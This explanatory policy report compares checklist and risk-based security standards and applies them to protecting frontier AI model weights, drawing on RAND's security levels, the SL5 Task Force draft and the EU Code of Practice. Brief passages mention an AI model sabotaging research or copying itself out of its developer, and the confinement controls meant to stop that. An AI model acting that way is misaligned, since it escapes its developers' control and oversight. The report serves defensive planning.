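# Control Checklists and Risk-Based Frameworks for Securing Frontier AI Developers

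## Checklists, risk-based frameworks and residual risk

A security standard sets out how an organisation should protect its computers, data and premises. Most standards follow one of two designs. A checklist, or prescriptive control list, names the safeguards that every covered organisation must have, whatever its own view of the risks. A risk-based framework requires the organisation to assess its risks and choose safeguards accordingly. Shops, banks, hospitals and defence contractors have worked under both designs for about twenty years, long enough for researchers to study some of the results.

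Legislators now face the same choice for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy grades nuclear facilities. State laws have so far centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to guard their models against theft and tampering, as Nee notes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

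Research on older standards is of limited help in estimating how much risk would remain if a law gave frontier AI developers a list of safeguards and they met every item on it, because most of the evidence concerns common criminals attacking ordinary firms.

### Controls, compliance and what is left over

A control is a specific safeguard, which may be technical (two-factor login), physical (a locked server room) or organisational (staff vetting). Compliance means meeting the written requirements of a standard, as judged by an auditor or by the organisation itself. A threat model describes the attackers a defence is meant to stop, including their means and aims. For example, the research organisation RAND grades protection for AI models in five security levels, each tied to the strongest attacker it should stop.

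Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Suppose a retailer puts the chance of a customer-data theft at 10% a year and the cost at $5 million, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A control that cuts the chance to 2% leaves a residual risk of $100,000 a year, which the retailer can weigh against the price of the next control. This calculation applies only to the attacker in the threat model. The same control might stop most ordinary criminals but make no difference to a foreign intelligence service, so the company's residual risk can be low for one attacker and high for another.

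Practitioners disagree about how closely compliance tracks residual risk, partly because they mean different things by "compliance". Ron Ross, a fellow at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET that the gap between compliant and secure is a "false argument", because complying with NIST's guidance means running a risk-management programme. Tom Etheridge of the security firm CrowdStrike replied in the same article that the two are separate, and described companies that passed a NIST audit but were then breached by a hired attack team within a day. CrowdStrike sells such attack exercises, and its clients are not a random sample of companies. Ross was defending compliance as NIST intends it, but an auditor may certify a company that has done much less.

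The main asset at risk in a frontier AI company is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model on other hardware without paying for the training. No one can revoke stolen weights the way a bank cancels a card number or an administrator resets a password, because the copy works without any connection to the developer. The thief can duplicate it, sell it, or retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. Almost all of the protection therefore has to work before or during the theft.

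### Two fixed lists

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is probably the best-known checklist in commercial security. The large card companies wrote the first version in 2004. They impose the standard by contract, through the banks that process card payments, on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It has twelve main requirements, divided into several hundred specific ones. A covered business must, among other things, use multi-factor login for access to the systems that hold card data, install patches for critical flaws within a month of release, have an approved vendor scan its internet-facing systems every three months, and commission a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year. It cannot skip a requirement on the grounds that its own risk of card theft is low. Large merchants generally need a formal assessment, while many small ones complete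 a self-assessment questionnaire.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is much shorter, with five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. According to *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the scheme began after staff at the intelligence agency GCHQ investigated attacks on several large organisations. They judged that a capable actor had broken into each one using techniques that were "far from cutting edge", and that one or more of five controls would have stopped every attack from progressing. Outside experts then proposed many additions. The designers kept the original five after testing each proposal against a single threat model, an attack from the internet with publicly known tools, and weighing it against the extra cost and difficulty of compliance.

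That reasoning supports the list for its stated purpose, but the investigators showed only that the attacks, as carried out, would have failed. A capable actor who used ordinary techniques because they were enough might have switched to better ones if those had been blocked. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, nevertheless advertises protection against "almost all cyber threats". That is plausible if it refers to the number of attacks, but it is misleading about the attackers, some of whom might adapt.

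Organisations can get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate for a fixed price by completing a self-assessment that an outside body validates. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an independent technical audit. In the year to March 2025, the NCSC counted 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 at the Plus level, so about three in four involved no outside testing of the controls. The scheme's failure rate was 1.1%, which could mean that applicants prepare well or that the test is easy to pass.

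### ISO 27001 step by step

ISO 27001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the leading international example of a risk-based framework. The current edition dates from 2022. The standard sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its security risks. A frontier AI developer seeking certification would go through roughly the following steps.

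The company first decides whether the certification will cover the whole business or only part of it. A developer might cover the customer data in its chat product and leave out the research cluster where it trains new models. The certificate would state the scope, but a customer who saw only the logo would not know it.

The company then does a risk assessment. It writes down how it will rate likelihood and consequence, and what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, names an owner for each, and ranks them. For example, it might list the risk that an engineer with access to the training cluster copies the weights to an outside server. It could rate the consequence as severe and the likelihood as low. The standard doesn't specify the right rating, and nobody has much data on how often such thefts happen.

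For each risk above the acceptable level, the company chooses a treatment. It can add controls, give up the risky activity, pass some of the loss to an insurer, or keep the risk. It must then compare its chosen controls with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 controls, to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary, explains why, states whether each one is in place, and gives a reason for leaving out any Annex A control. A risk treatment plan sets out the work still to do. The risk owners approve the plan and formally accept the residual risk.

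An outside certification body then audits the system in two stages, first reviewing the documents and the company's readiness, then checking how the system works in practice. It returns for surveillance audits, usually each year, and repeats the full audit every three years. The auditors check that the company followed a sound process and that the controls in its Statement of Applicability are working. They do not set their own limit on how much risk of weight theft is tolerable. The company's own staff accept that risk, although outsiders could suffer much of the harm from a stolen model.

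Annex A is also less specific than a checklist like PCI DSS. Its control on software flaws requires an organisation to find out about them, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures, but sets no deadline.

### NIST's framework and its catalogue

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is looser still. NIST (2024) describes version 2.0 as a taxonomy of outcomes for organisations of any size or sector, and NIST offers no official certificate for it. The framework groups the outcomes into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), each divided into categories and subcategories. An organisation records the outcomes it now achieves in a Current Profile and those it has chosen to aim for in a Target Profile, then plans its work to close the gap. Four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, describe how rigorous the organisation's risk management is.

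NIST says the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform", but the same document maps them to a list of possible controls "for immediate consideration", and some of the outcomes describe actions. The outcome of the Protect function, for instance, is that the organisation uses safeguards to manage its risks. The Recover function fits a frontier developer badly in cases of theft, because it deals with restoring assets and operations after an incident, and a company whose weights have leaked may have nothing to restore.

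Another NIST publication, Special Publication 800-53, combines elements of both designs. It is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and control enhancements in twenty families, written mainly for US federal agencies. An agency first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause in a given system, and the highest of the three ratings determines whether the system counts as low, moderate or high impact. Each impact level has a baseline, a set of controls and enhancements selected from the catalogue, with 149 at the low level and 370 at the high level. The baseline works like a checklist, but the agency then tailors it. It can drop controls that do not apply, substitute or add others, and fill in details that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the control on software flaws requires agencies to install security updates within a period that they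 define themselves. Groups with shared needs can also write an overlay, a document that adds to or changes the catalogue for a particular use.

### Means or ends, specific or general

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules by two distinctions that cut across the labels "checklist" and "risk-based". The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of safety rules for hazardous industries, adopts both. A rule can require a means (do this) or an end (achieve or avoid this). It can also target one contributor to a problem, which the framework calls the micro level, or the problem as a whole, which it calls the macro level. Together the distinctions yield four types of rule.

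| Type of rule | What it commands | Example from safety regulation | Invented example for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific means (prescriptive) | A named action or device | Install a particular type of valve | Use two-factor login on every account that can read the weights |
| Specific ends (outcome-based or performance-based) | A measurable result | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit | Show that a hired attack team cannot copy the weights within 60 days |
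| General means (management-based) | Planning and risk management | Carry out a threat and risk analysis | Assess the routes to theft each year and act on the findings |
| General ends (general duty or liability) | Avoidance of the final harm | Avoid a transport accident | Pay for the damage if someone steals the weights |

PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials mostly require specific measures. A law requiring ISO 27001 certification would instead be a management-based rule. As the National Academies observe, management-based rules are still prescriptive in the ordinary sense. This one would require companies to manage themselves in a particular way and allow no substitute.

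Each type of rule suits different conditions. According to *A System for Effective Rule Design*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Coglianese's argument, prescriptive rules fit risks that are similar across firms and fairly stable over time, while outcome-based rules need a regulator who can monitor compliance. *Management-Based Regulation*, the article in which Coglianese and Lazer developed the idea, argues that management-based rules can work where firms differ and their outputs are hard to monitor. Frontier developers do not clearly fit any one type. They are few and guard the same kind of asset, which favours a common list, but their attackers and technology change quickly.

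An outcome-based rule for weights needs an outcome that regulators can measure, and cybersecurity has few. The clearest example is recovery time. *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), a submission to the White House from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, cites a 2003 goal for important financial firms to resume clearing and settlement within two hours of a disruption. A regulator can time a firm's recovery but has no similar measure for theft of weights, because a year with an undetected theft looks the same as a year without one. A test by a hired attack team gives a measurable substitute, but only for attackers the team can imitate.

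Sources in this literature use the same terms differently. Some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that set measurable results, and others use it for rules that require management programmes. Coglianese puts these two kinds of rule in opposite corners of the table. Columbia University SIPA uses "macro" to mean loosely worded, whereas the National Academies use it for rules aimed at the whole problem. A requirement to give each user only the access their job needs is "macro" in SIPA's sense, because it is general, but arguably "micro" in the National Academies' sense, because it closes one route of attack.

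### Two rules about patching

The submission from Columbia University SIPA compares two US rules on patching, which means installing a vendor's fix for a software flaw. The Department of Defense requires contractors to identify, report and correct flaws "in a timely manner". A directive for pipeline operators, which the Transportation Security Administration later replaced, gave them 15 days to install a patch if the flaw had a "critical" severity score and appeared in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. They had 30 days to install any other patch.

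The first rule lets a company focus on its own risks, but leaves it unsure what the regulator will accept. A firm might fix a flaw in a month and then face a penalty because the regulator expected a fix within a week. The second rule removes this uncertainty, which helps inexperienced security teams and anyone who fears punishment after the fact. But it can take up a team's time with flaws that hardly matter, since attackers exploit only a small fraction of them, and a flaw that is critical in general may not be critical to a given company.

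For example, a developer might have two vulnerable servers. One is an isolated test machine with a critical flaw that attackers are known to exploit. The other stores model weights and has a moderate flaw that nobody has yet exploited. The pipeline rule would allow 15 days to fix the test machine and 30 to fix the weights server. A competent assessor would probably reverse the order, but an incompetent or self-serving one might allow six months for both.

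Columbia University SIPA's submission calls the pipeline rule one of the most performance-based cyber regulations ever written because it is specific and measurable, but that classification is doubtful. The rule requires companies to install patches, while the result the regulator wants is a pipeline that keeps running. The submission's table lists a similar rule, on patching every known-exploited flaw in public-facing systems, as a means. Under Coglianese's distinctions, the pipeline rule is a specific-means rule with a deadline. The submission is more convincing when it says that the rule was risk-based, with someone other than the company assessing the risk.

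The vague rule becomes more definite once someone has to check it. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide*, written for the Pentagon's contractor certification scheme, breaks "timely" into six points. The contractor must specify time limits for identifying, reporting and correcting flaws, and must meet all three. In the guide's worked example, a firm patches office computers every week and servers every month. The assessor therefore checks a list of deadlines, but the contractor sets them, and none of the six points imposes a maximum. At this level, the lowest in the scheme, the contractor also assesses itself.

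Fixed numbers go out of date. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers now use AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). A pipeline operator that took the full 15 days allowed under the old limit would have taken five times as long.

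The new directive is also a hybrid. CISA (2026) presents it as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly while deferring lower-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme for approving cloud services, lists the four facts that decide the deadline: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report from the Taiwanese outlet iThome, gives the possible deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. CISA wrote the formula, but an agency has to look at its own network to apply it. The formula is suited to defending against attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. A server that holds model weights should have no public address, so it would score lower on exposure, even though a patient intruder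 already inside the network might want it most.

### A difference of degree

Checklists and risk-based frameworks overlap. Risk-based frameworks contain lists, such as Annex A and the NIST baselines, and auditors often treat those lists as the standard. A NIST Community Profile similarly adds to the CSF a shared baseline of outcomes for a sector. If frontier developers agreed on a profile and a government made it a condition of contracts, it would look much like a checklist.

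Some checklists now give organisations discretion over how to meet them. Since version 4.0, PCI DSS has let businesses meet many requirements with controls they design themselves, provided that they analyse the risk and an assessor tests the controls. Cyber Essentials now has a route called Pathways for large organisations that cannot implement some of its five controls. They can seek certification by showing that other technical controls make them resilient to what the NCSC calls a "commodity attack".

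A checklist also contains a risk assessment, which its writers made once, for a typical organisation and an assumed attacker. The designers of Cyber Essentials specified that attacker. A legislator who copied a corporate IT checklist into a law for frontier developers would also adopt its assumed attacker, who in most such lists is a criminal seeking money.

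## Control lists written for frontier AI developers

Control lists for frontier AI developers assume much stronger attackers than corporate checklists do. RAND published one in 2024 that covers attackers from hobbyists to the most capable intelligence services. Two later documents build on it: a draft standard for the highest level of protection and a RAND report on protecting research ideas. NIST has also begun to adapt its catalogue of controls for AI developers.

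### RAND's attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to keep a range of attackers from copying the weights of a frontier model. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and on published accounts of real attacks. It does not cover sabotage, theft of training data or misuse of a model through the developer's own public service, so a developer could adopt every measure it lists and still be vulnerable to all three.

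RAND sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these grades. Each level has a benchmark, a set of measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for reaching it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some measures the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
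| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on output, specialised hardware for outside connections, four independent layers |
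| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3. OC3 includes both a criminal gang, which has money and tools but starts outside the company, and a disgruntled researcher, who may have little of either but can already reach the weights. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, and the SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

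The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the four lower levels. Systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers or most of them, whereas a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers' operations. A company that met the whole SL5 benchmark would therefore have only a plausible claim to be secure against most of those operations.

### How an attack leads to a control

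RAND's list has 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the model weights, in nine categories. They include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and an armed break-in. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in cases that were not public.

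Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These are five of the rows in RAND's table:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
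| Digital access to networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A side-channel attack reads secrets from the physical by-products of computing, such as radio emissions, power use or timing. Its row in the table shows how RAND used the scores to set the benchmarks. RAND placed defences against each vector at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, so the defences start at SL4. SL4 requires weight storage that resists eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on electromagnetic emissions, and it bans other devices near the equipment. SL5 adds countermeasures such as artificial noise and time delays, and requires the model's computations to take constant time so that timing reveals less. Under this scheme, a company that aims only for SL3 has no reason to spend money on side-channel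 defences.

Social engineering scores 3 even for amateurs, so defences against it begin at SL1 with multi-factor login. Slightly more advanced tricks can defeat the common forms of multi-factor login, so SL2 specifies hardware keys.

The rule determines only the level at which a defence first appears. RAND's researchers repeatedly consulted experts to decide the rest, including how much stronger a defence becomes at the next level. The benchmarks therefore depend on both the threat model and professional judgement.

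The scores are of little use for estimating residual risk. Experts judged each attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection, except that when an attack targeted a particular defence, they assumed the company had it. They did not score the attacks again with the SL4 or SL5 measures in place, so the table can show a company which attack routes it needs to block, but not how well those measures would block them. Each score also describes a single operation. RAND says that the leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an attack that usually fails could still succeed eventually.

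The scores are also rough. Each is a rounded "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed more about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5, and their views on side-channel attacks varied especially widely. The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and CISA's three-day patching deadline of 2026 suggests that the rows on software flaws are already out of date.

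In its text, RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for stronger ones. Its table shows at least nine, including planting a job candidate and getting past physical access controls. Someone designing a checklist around ordinary criminals would have little reason to include any of them.

### What the benchmarks are for

RAND placed its benchmarks closer to a checklist than to a risk-based framework such as the CSF. It argued that companies left to define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. Such differences may be acceptable when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but the theft of a frontier model could harm many other people.

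RAND nevertheless described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wanted them to inform, but not replace, security teams' decisions. A company might meet a benchmark's goal in a slightly different way, but the benchmarks would help show whether its security consistently fell short of what experts expect. RAND did not say which security level any particular model needs.

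At least one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles but explicitly not with its benchmarks. This is consistent with RAND's advice, but it makes a company's claim to have reached a level harder to check. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that staff use hardware keys than to confirm that a system would stop an attack by a criminal syndicate.

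The benchmarks' items vary a lot in precision, which would matter to a legislator turning them into a legal checklist. Keeping weights only on servers is easy to audit, but "promotion of a security mindset by organization management", an SL2 measure, is not. Some items incorporate whole government standards. SL3 includes NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that handle sensitive federal information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact cloud systems. Under SL3, companies also keep a risk register, which is a management requirement. Under SL4, they try to steal their own weights, manually and with automated tools. This comes close to an outcome-based rule, but the summary of the benchmark includes no pass mark.

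The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and had more basic disagreements about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

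There was more agreement on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which ones contribute most to security, so the RAND report gives little guidance on what to cut for a shorter legal list. The evidence for the measures is mostly expert opinion. RAND documented many real attacks, but its method did not include building a system to meet one of the benchmarks and then attacking it.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

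In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, special chips and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the many other controls needed, mostly from existing government baselines. The group hopes that a developer that has made these preparations could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

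The draft's threat model is an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is intended mainly for developers close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more inside the company than as products. It covers model weights, research that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into models and the output that comes out, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to that case.

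**The network.** The draft starts with an air gap, meaning that the network has no connection to any other. Staff would develop, train and use the most sensitive models there. The network can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. Nothing on the network is open to the public, so a developer could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempted models in production use from full isolation.

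**Weight enclaves.** Within this network, smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including the systems that train and run the model. An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers cannot write and run code interactively inside it. AI models that design and run their own experiments do so in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

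**Limits on outbound data.** The air gap would probably not be enough by itself, because RAND's experts scored digital access to such networks at 4 out of 5 for this attacker. The draft therefore also requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave. Weights can take up terabytes, while a model's text output is small, so a low cap can let answers through and still make copying the weights impractically slow. The cap works even if no one notices the attempt. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, a company can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine results before sending them out.

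This approach fails if the legitimate output is not much smaller than the weights, in which case Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls. RAND's experts had already disagreed about output limits in 2024. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

**Accelerators** are the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The draft requires them to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before the host can read them. This requires a built-in identity key, memory that the host cannot access, encrypted links to other chips, protection against physical tampering and a mechanism that rejects unsigned code.

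Current chips lack some of the necessary security features. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Existing designs also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data. Chip makers have to design these features into a product years before it goes on sale, so spending more on security would not be enough to comply with a law that required them at short notice.

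The draft's building requirements adapt the rules for the secure rooms where US agencies handle intelligence. Entrances must have two sets of interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. The racks that hold the model weights must weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. This requirement turns RAND's broad advice on side channels into a specification that engineers can test.

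**Staff.** Every position has one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at every level fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security-clearance form. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and with references. Employees are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Those at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at level 4 must also give notice of travel, and those at level 5 face restrictions after they leave the company. Only level 5 staff can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

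The draft also requires companies to screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so a company could comply fully and still expect a capable attacker to get through.

### Filling in NIST's blanks

Much of the draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's wording, fill in some of the blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, and add guidance. The developer fills in the remaining blanks. The secure-building rules are in a separate section because they have no direct equivalent in the catalogue.

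For example, one NIST control requires organisations to use diverse technologies for components they choose. The draft names the components (encryption devices between sites) and sets a minimum of two suppliers. Another control requires two people to approve certain actions. The developer still chooses the actions, but the guidance emphasises work with the weights and requires at least one approver to have the top sensitivity level. For the control on preventing data theft, the draft requires a bandwidth cap, which the developer sets according to the size of its model and its own threat model. The developer also decides how often to test the cap.

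Thiergart and colleagues highlight three questions that could change the design. They do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, or whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a nation-state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If the links cannot, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites. A speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites on physical media once a day.

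An appendix lists further gaps, including suitable bandwidth limits, how to screen foreign nationals, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether private accreditation of the secure areas means much. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager can certify them, whereas the government accredits its own secure rooms.

The draft's similarity to RAND's work is only weak evidence that either is right. Three of the security experts thanked in the draft also advised RAND in 2024, and the draft takes its description of the attacker from RAND. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed. They know what is practical inside a frontier developer, but their employers would bear the cost of a strict mandate.

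### Protecting ideas as well as files

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the 2024 method to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, so a bandwidth cap designed for terabytes of weights would not contain it. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, most from the earlier list. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and the risk from former staff.

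Their five "insight security levels" (ISLs) correspond to the same five attackers and build on the levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, developers informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, no one who works in one of the most sensitive compartments can work in another.

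The upper levels would intrude heavily on employees' lives. ISL4 requires staff to report certain relationships. It also makes holidays mandatory, partly because others may notice irregularities when the usual person is away. ISL5 adds travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether the advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against nation-states.

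Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes what a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a given idea from a given attacker. They do not say which ideas deserve protection, and they note that some could be shared publicly for everyone's benefit. They also do not rank the measures within a level. A company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

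The report also extends RAND's 2024 scoring by having experts rate the strength of the defences as well as the feasibility of the attacks. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Both sets are opinions, collected as yes-or-no answers and converted to a five-point scale, so the comparison shows where experts saw gaps but does not measure how often a defence would fail.

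### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's official counterpart to the Task Force's overlay is still at an early stage. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

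NIST plans overlays for five uses. Four are for organisations that use or adapt AI, including AI agents, and the fifth is for AI developers. The project covers model weights among other components. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline on predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft of the developer overlay. NIST describes the overlays as guidelines, so publication alone would not oblige private developers to follow them.

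### Who makes each decision

The four documents divide decisions between their writers and the developer in different ways.

| Document | Fixed or concrete controls | Parts that depend on a threat model | Choices left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on model weights | Concrete measures in each benchmark, all advisory | The level at which each defence first appears | The level to aim for, and other ways of reaching it |
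| Thiergart and colleagues | Air gap, single-site enclaves, signed code, two encryption devices per link, shielded racks | The bandwidth cap, the type of tamper protection, how many of the secure-building rules apply | Which models to cover, which actions need two approvals, how sensitive data screening should be |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Concrete measures in each benchmark, all advisory | The match between levels and attackers | Which ideas to protect, at what level and in what order |
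| NIST's overlay for developers | No draft listed | No draft listed | No draft listed |

The SL5 draft is the closest of the four to a checklist, but it leaves two of the most important decisions to the developer. The developer sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, so it could set the threshold just above its best current model. The developer also decides how long stealing the weights must take to count as infeasible. One developer might cap bandwidth so that copying the weights takes a month, and another so that it takes ten years, and both could say they had followed the draft. A government that made the standard mandatory would have to set these values itself or appoint someone to check developers' choices.

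## What laws and company policies require

No government requires developers to follow a list of controls as detailed as the SL5 draft. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires frontier AI developers to use a fixed set of controls to protect model weights. The EU comes closest, with a list of default controls that companies can replace with equivalents. California requires large developers to publish their own security practices and follow them, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A US defence law calls for security requirements in Pentagon contracts, but there is no public sign of them yet.

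Frontier developers can still fall under general security checklists. Pentagon contractors must meet NIST's SP 800-171 on systems that handle certain sensitive government information. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme requires network operators to grade their systems and apply the standard controls for each grade. Neither checklist is specific to model weights, and a Pentagon contractor may keep its weights on systems that SP 800-171 does not cover.

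### The EU's default controls

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

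The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) makes the broad term "adequate" more specific. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. This wording does not mention foreign intelligence services, so a company must include them only if it expects them to attack, a judgement it initially makes itself.

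The Security Goal is a management-based requirement. Appendix 4 of the Code is closer to a checklist, because it pairs each security objective with default controls. These are some of them:

| Objective | Default control |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of the devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent unauthorised access in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated security chip |
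| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation of people and programs, multi-factor login, and a check at least every six months |
| Keep out hostile applicants and contractors | Background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Confined environments around models |
| Detect suspicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

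A signatory to the Code must have each default control or an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer with its own key-management hardware could use that instead of the specified chip if it explained to the regulator why the keys were equally safe. The Code also lets signatories phase in the controls as a model's capabilities grow.

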